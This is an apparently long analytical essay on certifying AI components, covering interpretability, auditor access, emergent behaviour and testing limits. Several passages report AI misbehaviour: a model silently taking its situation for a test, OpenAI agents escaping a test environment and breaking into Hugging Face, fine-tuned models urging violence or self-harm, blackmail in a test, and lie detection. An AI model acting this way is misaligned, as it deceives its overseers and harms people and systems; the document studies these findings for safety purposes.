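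The programmers of a traditional chess program, written without machine learning, can read every line of its code, but they cannot say what it will play in a new position without running it. If they could, they would play as well as the program does. Safety engineers already know that being able to read code does not guarantee being able to predict what it will do. The more modest advantage of readable code is that a reviewer who finds a mistake can point to the line, correct it and argue that the rest of the program still works as before. By contrast, retraining a network to remove one mistake may change its answers to any other input.

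Authorities can evidently approve things they do not understand if they have other grounds for confidence. For a learned detector, the obvious ground is testing, but opacity is a problem there too, because nobody knows why the detector passed.

### Why the reason for a passed test matters

Explanation can seem irrelevant to physical safety. A person refused a loan can use an explanation to contest the decision, but an explanation cannot undo an injury, and safety rules exist to prevent injuries. A fully explained robot might also remain unpredictable because its many parts interact with one another and with their surroundings, in which case the real obstacle would be emergence rather than opacity.

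The reply is that a test result holds only under certain conditions, and one cannot tell where those conditions end without knowing why the system passed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways. One may use features that remain reliable in other settings, while the other uses shortcuts such as the snow behind the bears.

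One of London's own examples supports this reply. A network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than the general population, because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. London defended the prediction as accurate for patients who receive standard care, and thought the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is fair, but recognising the mistake requires knowing why the predicted risk was low. The network would do well on records from any hospital with the same practice. Only someone who knew about the intensive care could say that the prediction would fail in a hospital that sent asthma patients home.

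Explanation therefore seems to help physical safety indirectly, by helping testers choose which conditions to vary. The explanation need not be complete to be useful in this way. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that doctors may judge more accurately with an explanation that only approximates the model's reasoning.

Boris Babic and colleagues, whose paper HealthExec covers in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, distinguish interpretable models, which people can read directly, from explainable ones. In an explainable system, a second, simpler function imitates the opaque model, which still makes the decisions. The imitation may be close on average but wrong in rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

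### How far interpretability has come

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has a team that studies what happens inside them. The team publishes its results on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it introduces the subject by writing that "nobody really knows how [the models] work internally".

Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability deals with activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Unlike the frozen weights, activations change with each input. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot simply label the units. Instead, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then look at which inputs activate each feature and name it. To test whether a feature has any influence,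 they change it while the model is running and watch the output.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers have extracted millions of features in this way, but that many behaviours remain unexplained. Training a tool that traces computations from one layer to the next can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters, and Barez and colleagues consider it intractable for the largest models. The second network is also only a stand-in for the model and may produce the same outputs through different computations. If researchers find nothing in it that corresponds to deception, they therefore cannot conclude that the model is free of deception. Most of this work is on language models. Large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks, a common type in image recognition, remain limited, so inspectors of pedestrian detectors have even less evidence to work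 from.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for describing a language model's activations in ordinary English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The method trains two language models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model took its situation for a test without mentioning this in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating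 a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

Such a description covers only the activations at particular points in a particular text. It indicates what information is present there, but not how the weights produced that information or what they will do with other inputs. It can also be wrong. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The analysts used a similar tool, which may confabulate, so they treated a concept as solid evidence only if it came up consistently across positions in the text.

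The same summary describes an experiment on emotions. Analysts compared the model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions to find a direction in the activations for each emotion. Destructive actions increased when the analysts pushed the activations towards positive emotions and decreased when they pushed them towards negative ones. Few people would have guessed this. Because the analysts intervened in the running model, the result is evidence of causation and not just correlation, but it covers only a few directions in a very large model.

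As of late 2026, an inspector can learn some specific things by examining a model's internals, including things its outputs do not show. But approval by inspection would require a statement about the model's behaviour across its whole operational domain, and current methods do not provide one. Barez and colleagues recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several, not as a guarantee.

### What auditors gain from access

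Outside auditors often cannot use these methods because companies do not let them see the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test sets, try out attacks |
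| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Use that information to guide attacks |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Compute attacks, study internal mechanisms, look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, results of internal tests | Trace faults to data and design decisions, choose better tests |

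White-box access has its clearest advantage in the search for failures. To find an image that the detector misreads, an auditor with black-box access has to guess at changes and try them. With white-box access, the auditor can compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each pixel that increases the error, and change the pixels accordingly.

Queries are also limited because they can reveal a failure but not rule one out. Casper and colleagues discuss a language model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. A set of even-handed answers is weak evidence against this. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence.

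*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit. According to the paper, this access works for any type of model and lets the auditor observe the behaviour that users will get.

Two experiments from November 2026 provide quantitative evidence on this disagreement. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to carry out audits with varying access, data and computing power. Access mattered little for measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups, because the outputs already contain the necessary information. It mattered most for detecting when a developer presents the model's response to one input as its response to another. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at this.

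The third task was to detect lies by four large language models that had been told to deceive. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of lies from honest answers. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any of the model's hidden layers averaged 0.90. With the activations of one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 after training on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Adding more layers improved the scores by almost nothing. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that were absent from the training data, the average fell to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did about as well as guessing. Probes are learned components, and learned components usually do worse in unfamiliar conditions.

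Liu and Yang found that an auditor can sometimes examine a model very well without access to its internals. They made 24 copies of their stroke models and planted one flaw in each, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited every copy three times through queries alone and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits. In a side experiment on two unaltered neural networks, its description accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs when it used only queries, and 95.1 per cent when it also had the weights.

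These audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count as problems, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A script that Liu and Yang wrote with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24.

The two results are compatible. An auditor can vary the 25 inputs of a stroke model one at a time and in pairs, but this is not feasible for the 150,528 numbers in a camera image or for everything a user might type. For such models internal access probably adds more, though the evidence is still thin. Goyal and colleagues mention an exercise in which teams searched for an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it and a team limited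 to queries did not, but the exercise does not show how much the weights helped and how much the data did. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) does not claim that internal access improves audits in general. It includes a sensible control, in which the auditor receives internal evidence from a different case.

Much of what keeps auditors out is secrecy, which a law could lift. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers can often only query a system, while the company's own teams may see everything. Companies worry that trade secrets and the models themselves will leak. Casper and colleagues propose several ways to limit that risk. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave, or work in secure rooms on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors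 do at nuclear facilities. In either case, they would have confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

In practice, access can be much narrower, even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues write that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report.

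## Emergent behaviour and reasoning from parts to the whole

The third assumption behind component-based regulation is that parts combine predictably. An inspector with full access to a pedestrian detector would still have examined only the detector, and the authority has to approve the car. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole that nobody specified and that engineers cannot in practice derive from its separately examined parts. People who write about AI use the word for three different things:

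- Interaction: sound components combine into an unsafe product.
- Training: a single model acquires abilities or tendencies that its developers never specified.
- Populations: systems that are acceptable one at a time influence one another on a road, in a market or through training data.

Safety engineers have studied interaction for decades. Most of the evidence on training dates from 2022 or later and concerns language models, and the evidence on populations is still limited.

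### Sound parts in an unsafe whole

In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried collision-avoidance systems that worked, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. But an air traffic controller, who could not see this advice, had just told the first crew to descend. They followed his instruction while the second crew followed their system's, so both aircraft descended. The controller was also working alone, and the main telephone lines were out of service. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* gives the collision as one example of a failure that nobody predicted from a system's components, their interactions or its design.

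After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident in any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. The theory is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of either property. Commercial flying has also become much safer since 1984, although aircraft have become more complex.

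Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a related idea into STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a property of the whole system and an accident as a failure of control. Analysts using it draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and they include drivers, managers and regulators as well as machines. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. For example, braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there is dangerous when a lorry is close behind, even if the brakes work perfectly.

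One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the touchdown sensors registered a jolt from the legs unfolding, and the software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken. The sensors responded to a jolt, as such sensors do, and the software met the requirements its programmers had received.

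Rushby describes two ways in which a system can fail after engineers have verified its parts and their combination. They may have verified every property they thought of and missed one that mattered. This is easy to do when the property has no meaning at the level of the parts, as "collision" has none for a brake or a steering motor. Or they may have missed an interaction. In Rushby's notation, where ‖ means "running together with" and ⊢ means "guarantees", it is possible that

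A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P.

A car's main computer may run both a pedestrian detector and a program that draws the map. When engineers test the computer with the detector alone, warnings arrive in time, and the computer also passes its test with the map program alone. When both programs run together, the map program may take so much processor time that the warnings arrive late. Designers can prevent this by giving each program a fixed share of the processor. They can't prevent every interaction between components this way, because some happen through the physical machine. In the Concorde crash of 2000, for example, a piece of a burst tyre struck the wing and a fuel tank ruptured.

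### Failures that come together

The two detectors from the first section would miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases if their misses were independent. Suppose instead that the radar misses 5 per cent of the people whom the camera misses. The chance that both miss is then

1/1,000 × 5/100 = 5/100,000,

which is fifty times the independent figure. Separate tests would not reveal this, so someone has to try the radar on the camera's misses. Among 400 such people, independence predicts 0.4 radar misses and the 5 per cent figure predicts 20. That is a clear result, but the team needs about 400,000 cases to collect 400 camera misses.

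Engineers' standard correction for dependent failures in hardware is the beta factor, the share of one part's failures that are expected to affect its twin as well. In this example it is 5 per cent. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating it, but the checklist was meant for hardware, with questions about separate cabling and different designs, for example. Two learned detectors may share less visible things, such as training scenes with few wheelchairs or labellers who tend to overlook people behind parked cars.

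Building the second version separately helps less than one might expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because different people made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Similarly, unusual pedestrians may be difficult for both a camera and a radar, although the two sensors measure different things.

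Learned components also make it harder to replace one part without affecting the rest. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) states the principle as "changing anything changes everything". A model mixes all its inputs, so if one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. Changing one model can also disrupt another that was trained on its output. For example, if an old detector reports pedestrians as 2 metres nearer than they are, a braking program trained on its reports learns to allow for the error. If the maker then installs a more accurate detector, the car will stop 2 metres too far forward. This makes the car more dangerous even though the new detector does better on every test of the detector alone.

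This conflicts with the definition of a component as something engineers can replace on its own. A supplier can sell an improved headlamp for an existing car because the other parts do not depend on the old one's faults.

### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit sums right, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion. For Google's LaMDA, the sharp rise came at 68 billion.

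Another of their cases shows how such jumps can mislead experts who rely on tests of smaller models. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. A later model of the same general type, with 540 billion parameters, passed the test.

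In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how people had scored the answers. If a model has an independent chance p of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right, its chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵, while its average number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − p).

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
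|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's sums by counting wrong digits, the jump disappeared. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models were sometimes right. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

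Wei and colleagues had already noted that scores without partial credit can hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation, and later work mostly agrees. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous measures and in the internal workings of a single model during training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that a group led by Du found that certain abilities appear only once a model's pre-training loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when continuous scores are used.

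Chance can also affect whether a capability seems to emerge suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that copies of a model trained on addition with different random seeds fell into two groups when tested on longer numbers than those in training, one good at the task and one poor. Someone who trains a single model at each size may therefore see a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on which group each model falls into. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found abrupt, random jumps during training, using language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size.

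Attempts to forecast models' abilities have had mixed success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict a larger model's performance on particular tasks from the losses of smaller ones, and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to a more reliable pattern, in which models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed. An internal structure that forms earlier in training predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired a particular ability (rank correlation 0.977). The warning typically came about 15 per cent of the training run in advance. The method needs a known internal precursor, which researchers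 have identified for very few abilities, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models.

For a regulator, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. A drug dose with one wrong digit can kill the patient, and a program for breaking into a computer either works or fails. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to predict some jumps by measuring something that changes gradually. This works only if someone has thought of the ability and built a test for it, so the problem of the missing specification remains.

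### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training can also produce tendencies that nobody wanted. Companies often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers containing undisclosed security flaws. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

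*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls for this result. In one, the training answers contained secure code. In the other, they contained the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Neither version became broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone did not cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

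The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. The best-known rate, 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were striking. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison with four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked each of the eight questions 30 times, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning fully aligned.

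| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so some of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure code. After fine-tuning on insecure code, none of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on questions from a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, so a buyer who tested only their knowledge would have noticed no change.

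The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only two showed it with both of the random seeds they tried, and three more showed it with one. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misbehaviour usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned the programming task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided it completely while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models in that experiment, and stopping early never prevented this at the same level of skill, probably because the advice was so close to the questions about harm.

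Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside each data set. They scored the change in misbehaviour from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Twelve of the data sets had a harmless counterpart with the same questions but good answers, and fine-tuning on these counterparts produced almost no change. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect a general decline in ability. Qwen3.8's score may be near zero because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

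Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation between model size and susceptibility. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent cases only above 200 billion, so the two results do not really conflict.

Some evidence also casts doubt on the word "emergent". Giordani compared a Qwen model before its safety training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The original model and the one trained on insecure code gave a harmful sentence similar probabilities, while the safety-trained model gave it a lower one. On this account, training on insecure code weakens the safety training and the older behaviour returns. A developer who knew the original model would find this behaviour less mysterious, but a manufacturer who bought only the safety-trained version would be just as surprised.

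### A base model as a certified part

Suppose an authority certified a language model the way it certifies a headlamp and allowed manufacturers to build on it. A manufacturer of hospital software might fine-tune the model on its own records. The authority's findings about the original would then apply only partly to the adapted version, because fine-tuning changes the weights and can alter behaviour unrelated to the new examples.

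Such effects can also run in the opposite direction from Betley's experiment. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI-written code, fine-tuned models on comments that people had posted online. The models then wrote code with more security flaws, though it passed the functional tests at least as well as before. Hostile comments increased the flaws by 34 per cent, and ordinary comments increased them by less than half as much. A manufacturer could therefore make a model's code less secure without training it on any harmful examples.

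The obvious remedy is to retest the adapted model, but it is hard to decide what to test. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues studied, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight standard questions, yet it raised discrimination by an average of 0.18 on their scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which attempts to correct a model only hid the problem, so that the model passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a particular context triggered it.

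A certificate for the base model would still have some value. It could cover the unmodified model, and manufacturers could use the developer's test results to decide where to look for problems. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) gave models their test questions before fine-tuning and recorded the activations, which they could use to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. If this holds more widely, a developer could give its customers a list of weak points. But it would be unwise to let the certificate replace tests of the adapted model in the way that a headlamp's approval replaces part of the examination of a car.

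### Systems that influence one another

Motorway traffic sometimes stops with no accident or roadworks ahead. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance travels backwards until cars stop. Every car and driver may be behaving acceptably. Rushby gives these phantom jams as an example of emergence.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed something similar in a 2020 pricing experiment with learning programs. The programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market, and each learned by trial and error which prices brought its own firm the most profit. They could not communicate and had not been instructed to cooperate, yet prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival also cut its price, and over the following rounds both returned to the earlier high price. An inspector who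 examined one program before it interacted with the other would have found a program designed to learn profitable prices, but no agreement between the two.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market much simpler than a real one, and high prices don't cause physical injuries. The comparable worry for physical products is that driverless cars from several makers will react to one another in ways no maker tested. An authority that approves one type of car at a time would have difficulty detecting such reactions. So far, this is more a plausible worry than a documented cause of accidents.

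Models can also influence one another through training data, because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. In *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a news report for Live Science, Hughes (2026) describes research in which models picked up violent tendencies from other models' output even though the training data never mentioned violence. The same research found that a preference for owls could spread in this way.

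Researchers at Google DeepMind found a related problem in the company's Gemini models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines why deleting bad training examples often fails to remove the behaviour they seem to teach. Two of the behaviours studied, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly artificial test, came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having another teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, while deleting the same prompts from the training data did not. No one could say which features of the text carried the behaviour. A manufacturer that inspects its training data line by line may therefore still pick up a fault from a model it has never examined.

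### What makes these systems hard to predict

For driverless cars, ships and drones, there is a serious argument that autonomy, the ability to learn and opacity are all irrelevant, although legal writers often blame them for the problems robots pose. These robots are autonomous only in that they run without a person at the controls; they do not choose their own aims. With frozen weights, they don't learn while in use. On this view, even a full explanation of how they work would not make them predictable.

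On this argument, the unexpected behaviour has other causes, which a crewless ship illustrates. The ship has cameras, radar, lidar and sonar. One set of programs labels what the sensors pick up, another combines the labels into a map, and a planner uses the map to choose a course. An error in a label passes into the map and then into the course. The system has hundreds or thousands of such interdependent parts, which makes it complex. Its surroundings also vary almost without limit. Just 20 conditions that are either present or absent, such as fog or a broken harbour light, give 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Each course the ship takes also affects what it meets next. Finally, the learned components are non-linear, so a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Together, these features produce unexpected behaviour even though the machine itself does not change.

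It would follow that regulators should focus less on explanations and more on observing the whole machine in a wide range of situations. Precautions such as duplicating a part or running it below its rated load are said to do little for software, so the proposed alternative is testing in simulation on a very large scale.

The claim about transparency is partly right. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules are short and fully known, yet there is no general method for determining whether a given pattern will eventually die out. A car with fully readable code could likewise surprise its designers in traffic.

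But the part of the argument about non-linearity seems to depend on opacity. A thermostat is also non-linear, since a tiny change in temperature can switch the heating on, but this causes no concern because the dial shows the temperature at which it happens. A detector's sudden changes are dangerous because nobody knows which inputs cause them. Katz and colleagues proved properties of small collision-avoidance networks, which are also non-linear, for every input in a stated range. If engineers could do the same for a camera network, they would remove one source of surprises, though they would still face a complex machine in a varied world.

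Understanding a system's internals also helps with other kinds of emergence. If engineers knew why the camera and the radar each miss certain people, they could judge whether the causes overlap without waiting for 400,000 cases. The best example so far comes from fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a language model's activations that misaligned answers rely on. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Partial transparency was therefore enough to remove one instance of emergence, although even full transparency would not remove emergence altogether.

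Dismissing learning is also safer for ships than for language models. A language model's weights may be frozen in use, but a customer may have fine-tuned them after the developer finished its safety tests, too late for the certificate to cover the change.

### Fact or ignorance

Philosophers distinguish strong emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole also affects its parts, from weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole can be worked out from the parts, but only by simulation. Rushby thinks weak emergence is another name for behaviour that current theories do not explain, which would make it depend on what people know rather than on the system itself. Ordinary traffic jams look emergent until a model includes the rule that a fast car stuck behind a slow one has to brake, and more sophisticated models predict even phantom jams. Chemists had good theories of how substances react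 long before quantum mechanics explained the reactions in terms of atoms.

Rushby therefore traces emergent misbehaviour to incomplete knowledge of what people will require of the whole system, what each component can do, and how the components interact. The definition of emergence used here is consistent with this view because it includes the phrase "cannot in practice", so an ability stops being emergent in this sense once someone can forecast it.

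*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) draws more on complexity science, where emergence can also mean that a system has acquired a simpler, coarser description that works at a higher level, as when a gas is described by its temperature. Emergence in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the system. It isn't what worries a safety authority, because an emergent property of this kind can be perfectly predictable.

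Treating emergence as a gap in knowledge does not make it easier to approve a system today, because an authority has to decide with the knowledge it has. But it does suggest that engineers can record what they do not know about each part, and replace a poorly understood part with a simpler one when there are too many unknowns. They can also remove functions that the product does not need, which are numerous in a general-purpose language model used only to sort hospital letters.

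### Bridges and aircraft

Ordinary engineering products have emergent properties too, and authorities have long regulated them successfully. Flutter is a vibration in which a wing and the air flowing past it reinforce each other's motion until the wing breaks. It does not appear in the wing or the air alone. Aviation authorities require makers of large aircraft to show that flutter does not occur even at speeds 15 per cent above the highest in the design. According to Rushby, the FAA certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines because of unanticipated interactions (it also certifies propellers).

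One reply is that AI is a different kind of system. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, classes most traditional engineering as complicated systems, which experts can take apart and predict, and AI as a complex system, whose parts adapt to one another. The white paper offers no data for this division, and London's Millennium Bridge does not fit it. The footbridge is a traditional structure, but it showed both adaptation and feedback. When it opened in June 2000, it began to sway sideways, and the people on it adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. It closed after two days, engineers found the cause and fitted dampers, and it reopened in 2002.

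The objection therefore refutes the claim that emergence alone makes approval impossible. Approval was possible in these cases because engineers had observed the whole structure and understood the mechanism well enough to write equations for it, and those equations also apply to the next wing or bridge. Engineers could also use safety margins because, in the relevant range, a higher speed or heavier load is a harder test, so a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 30.

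Learned components offer much less of this. A team can test a detector on images 15 per cent darker than it expects on the road, but a detector that finds a pedestrian in the darker image may miss the same person in a slightly brighter one. What engineers learn about a detector's faults may no longer apply once the maker retrains it.

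## How much testing before approval can show

An authority that cannot infer a car's safety from its parts can still have the whole car driven and count the failures. This doesn't require it to define a pedestrian or trace how the map program affects the detector's timing. The rarer the failure, the less this testing can show, and a short calculation gives the limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a run without failures, p may be zero, or it may be larger and the system lucky. By convention, testers rule out any p that would have given such a run a chance of less than 5 per cent. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

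(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n.

A detector that has found 3,000 pedestrians without a miss therefore has a miss rate of at most about one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate of one in a million, which the camera and radar would reach together if their misses were independent, a team needs three million cases without a miss. If there is one miss, the team can still show that rate, but it needs about 4.7 million cases in total. With two misses, it needs about 6.3 million.

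Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit another way in 1993. If testers have no other evidence and start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours, so a year without failure gives only an even chance of a second.

### Miles and flight hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

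That is the easiest version of the task because it assumes the car kills nobody during the test and shows only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder versions, and repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
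|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the car were only 5 per cent better, showing a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 cars. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

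Aviation has a stricter target, usually no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for a large aircraft. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single machine or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure.

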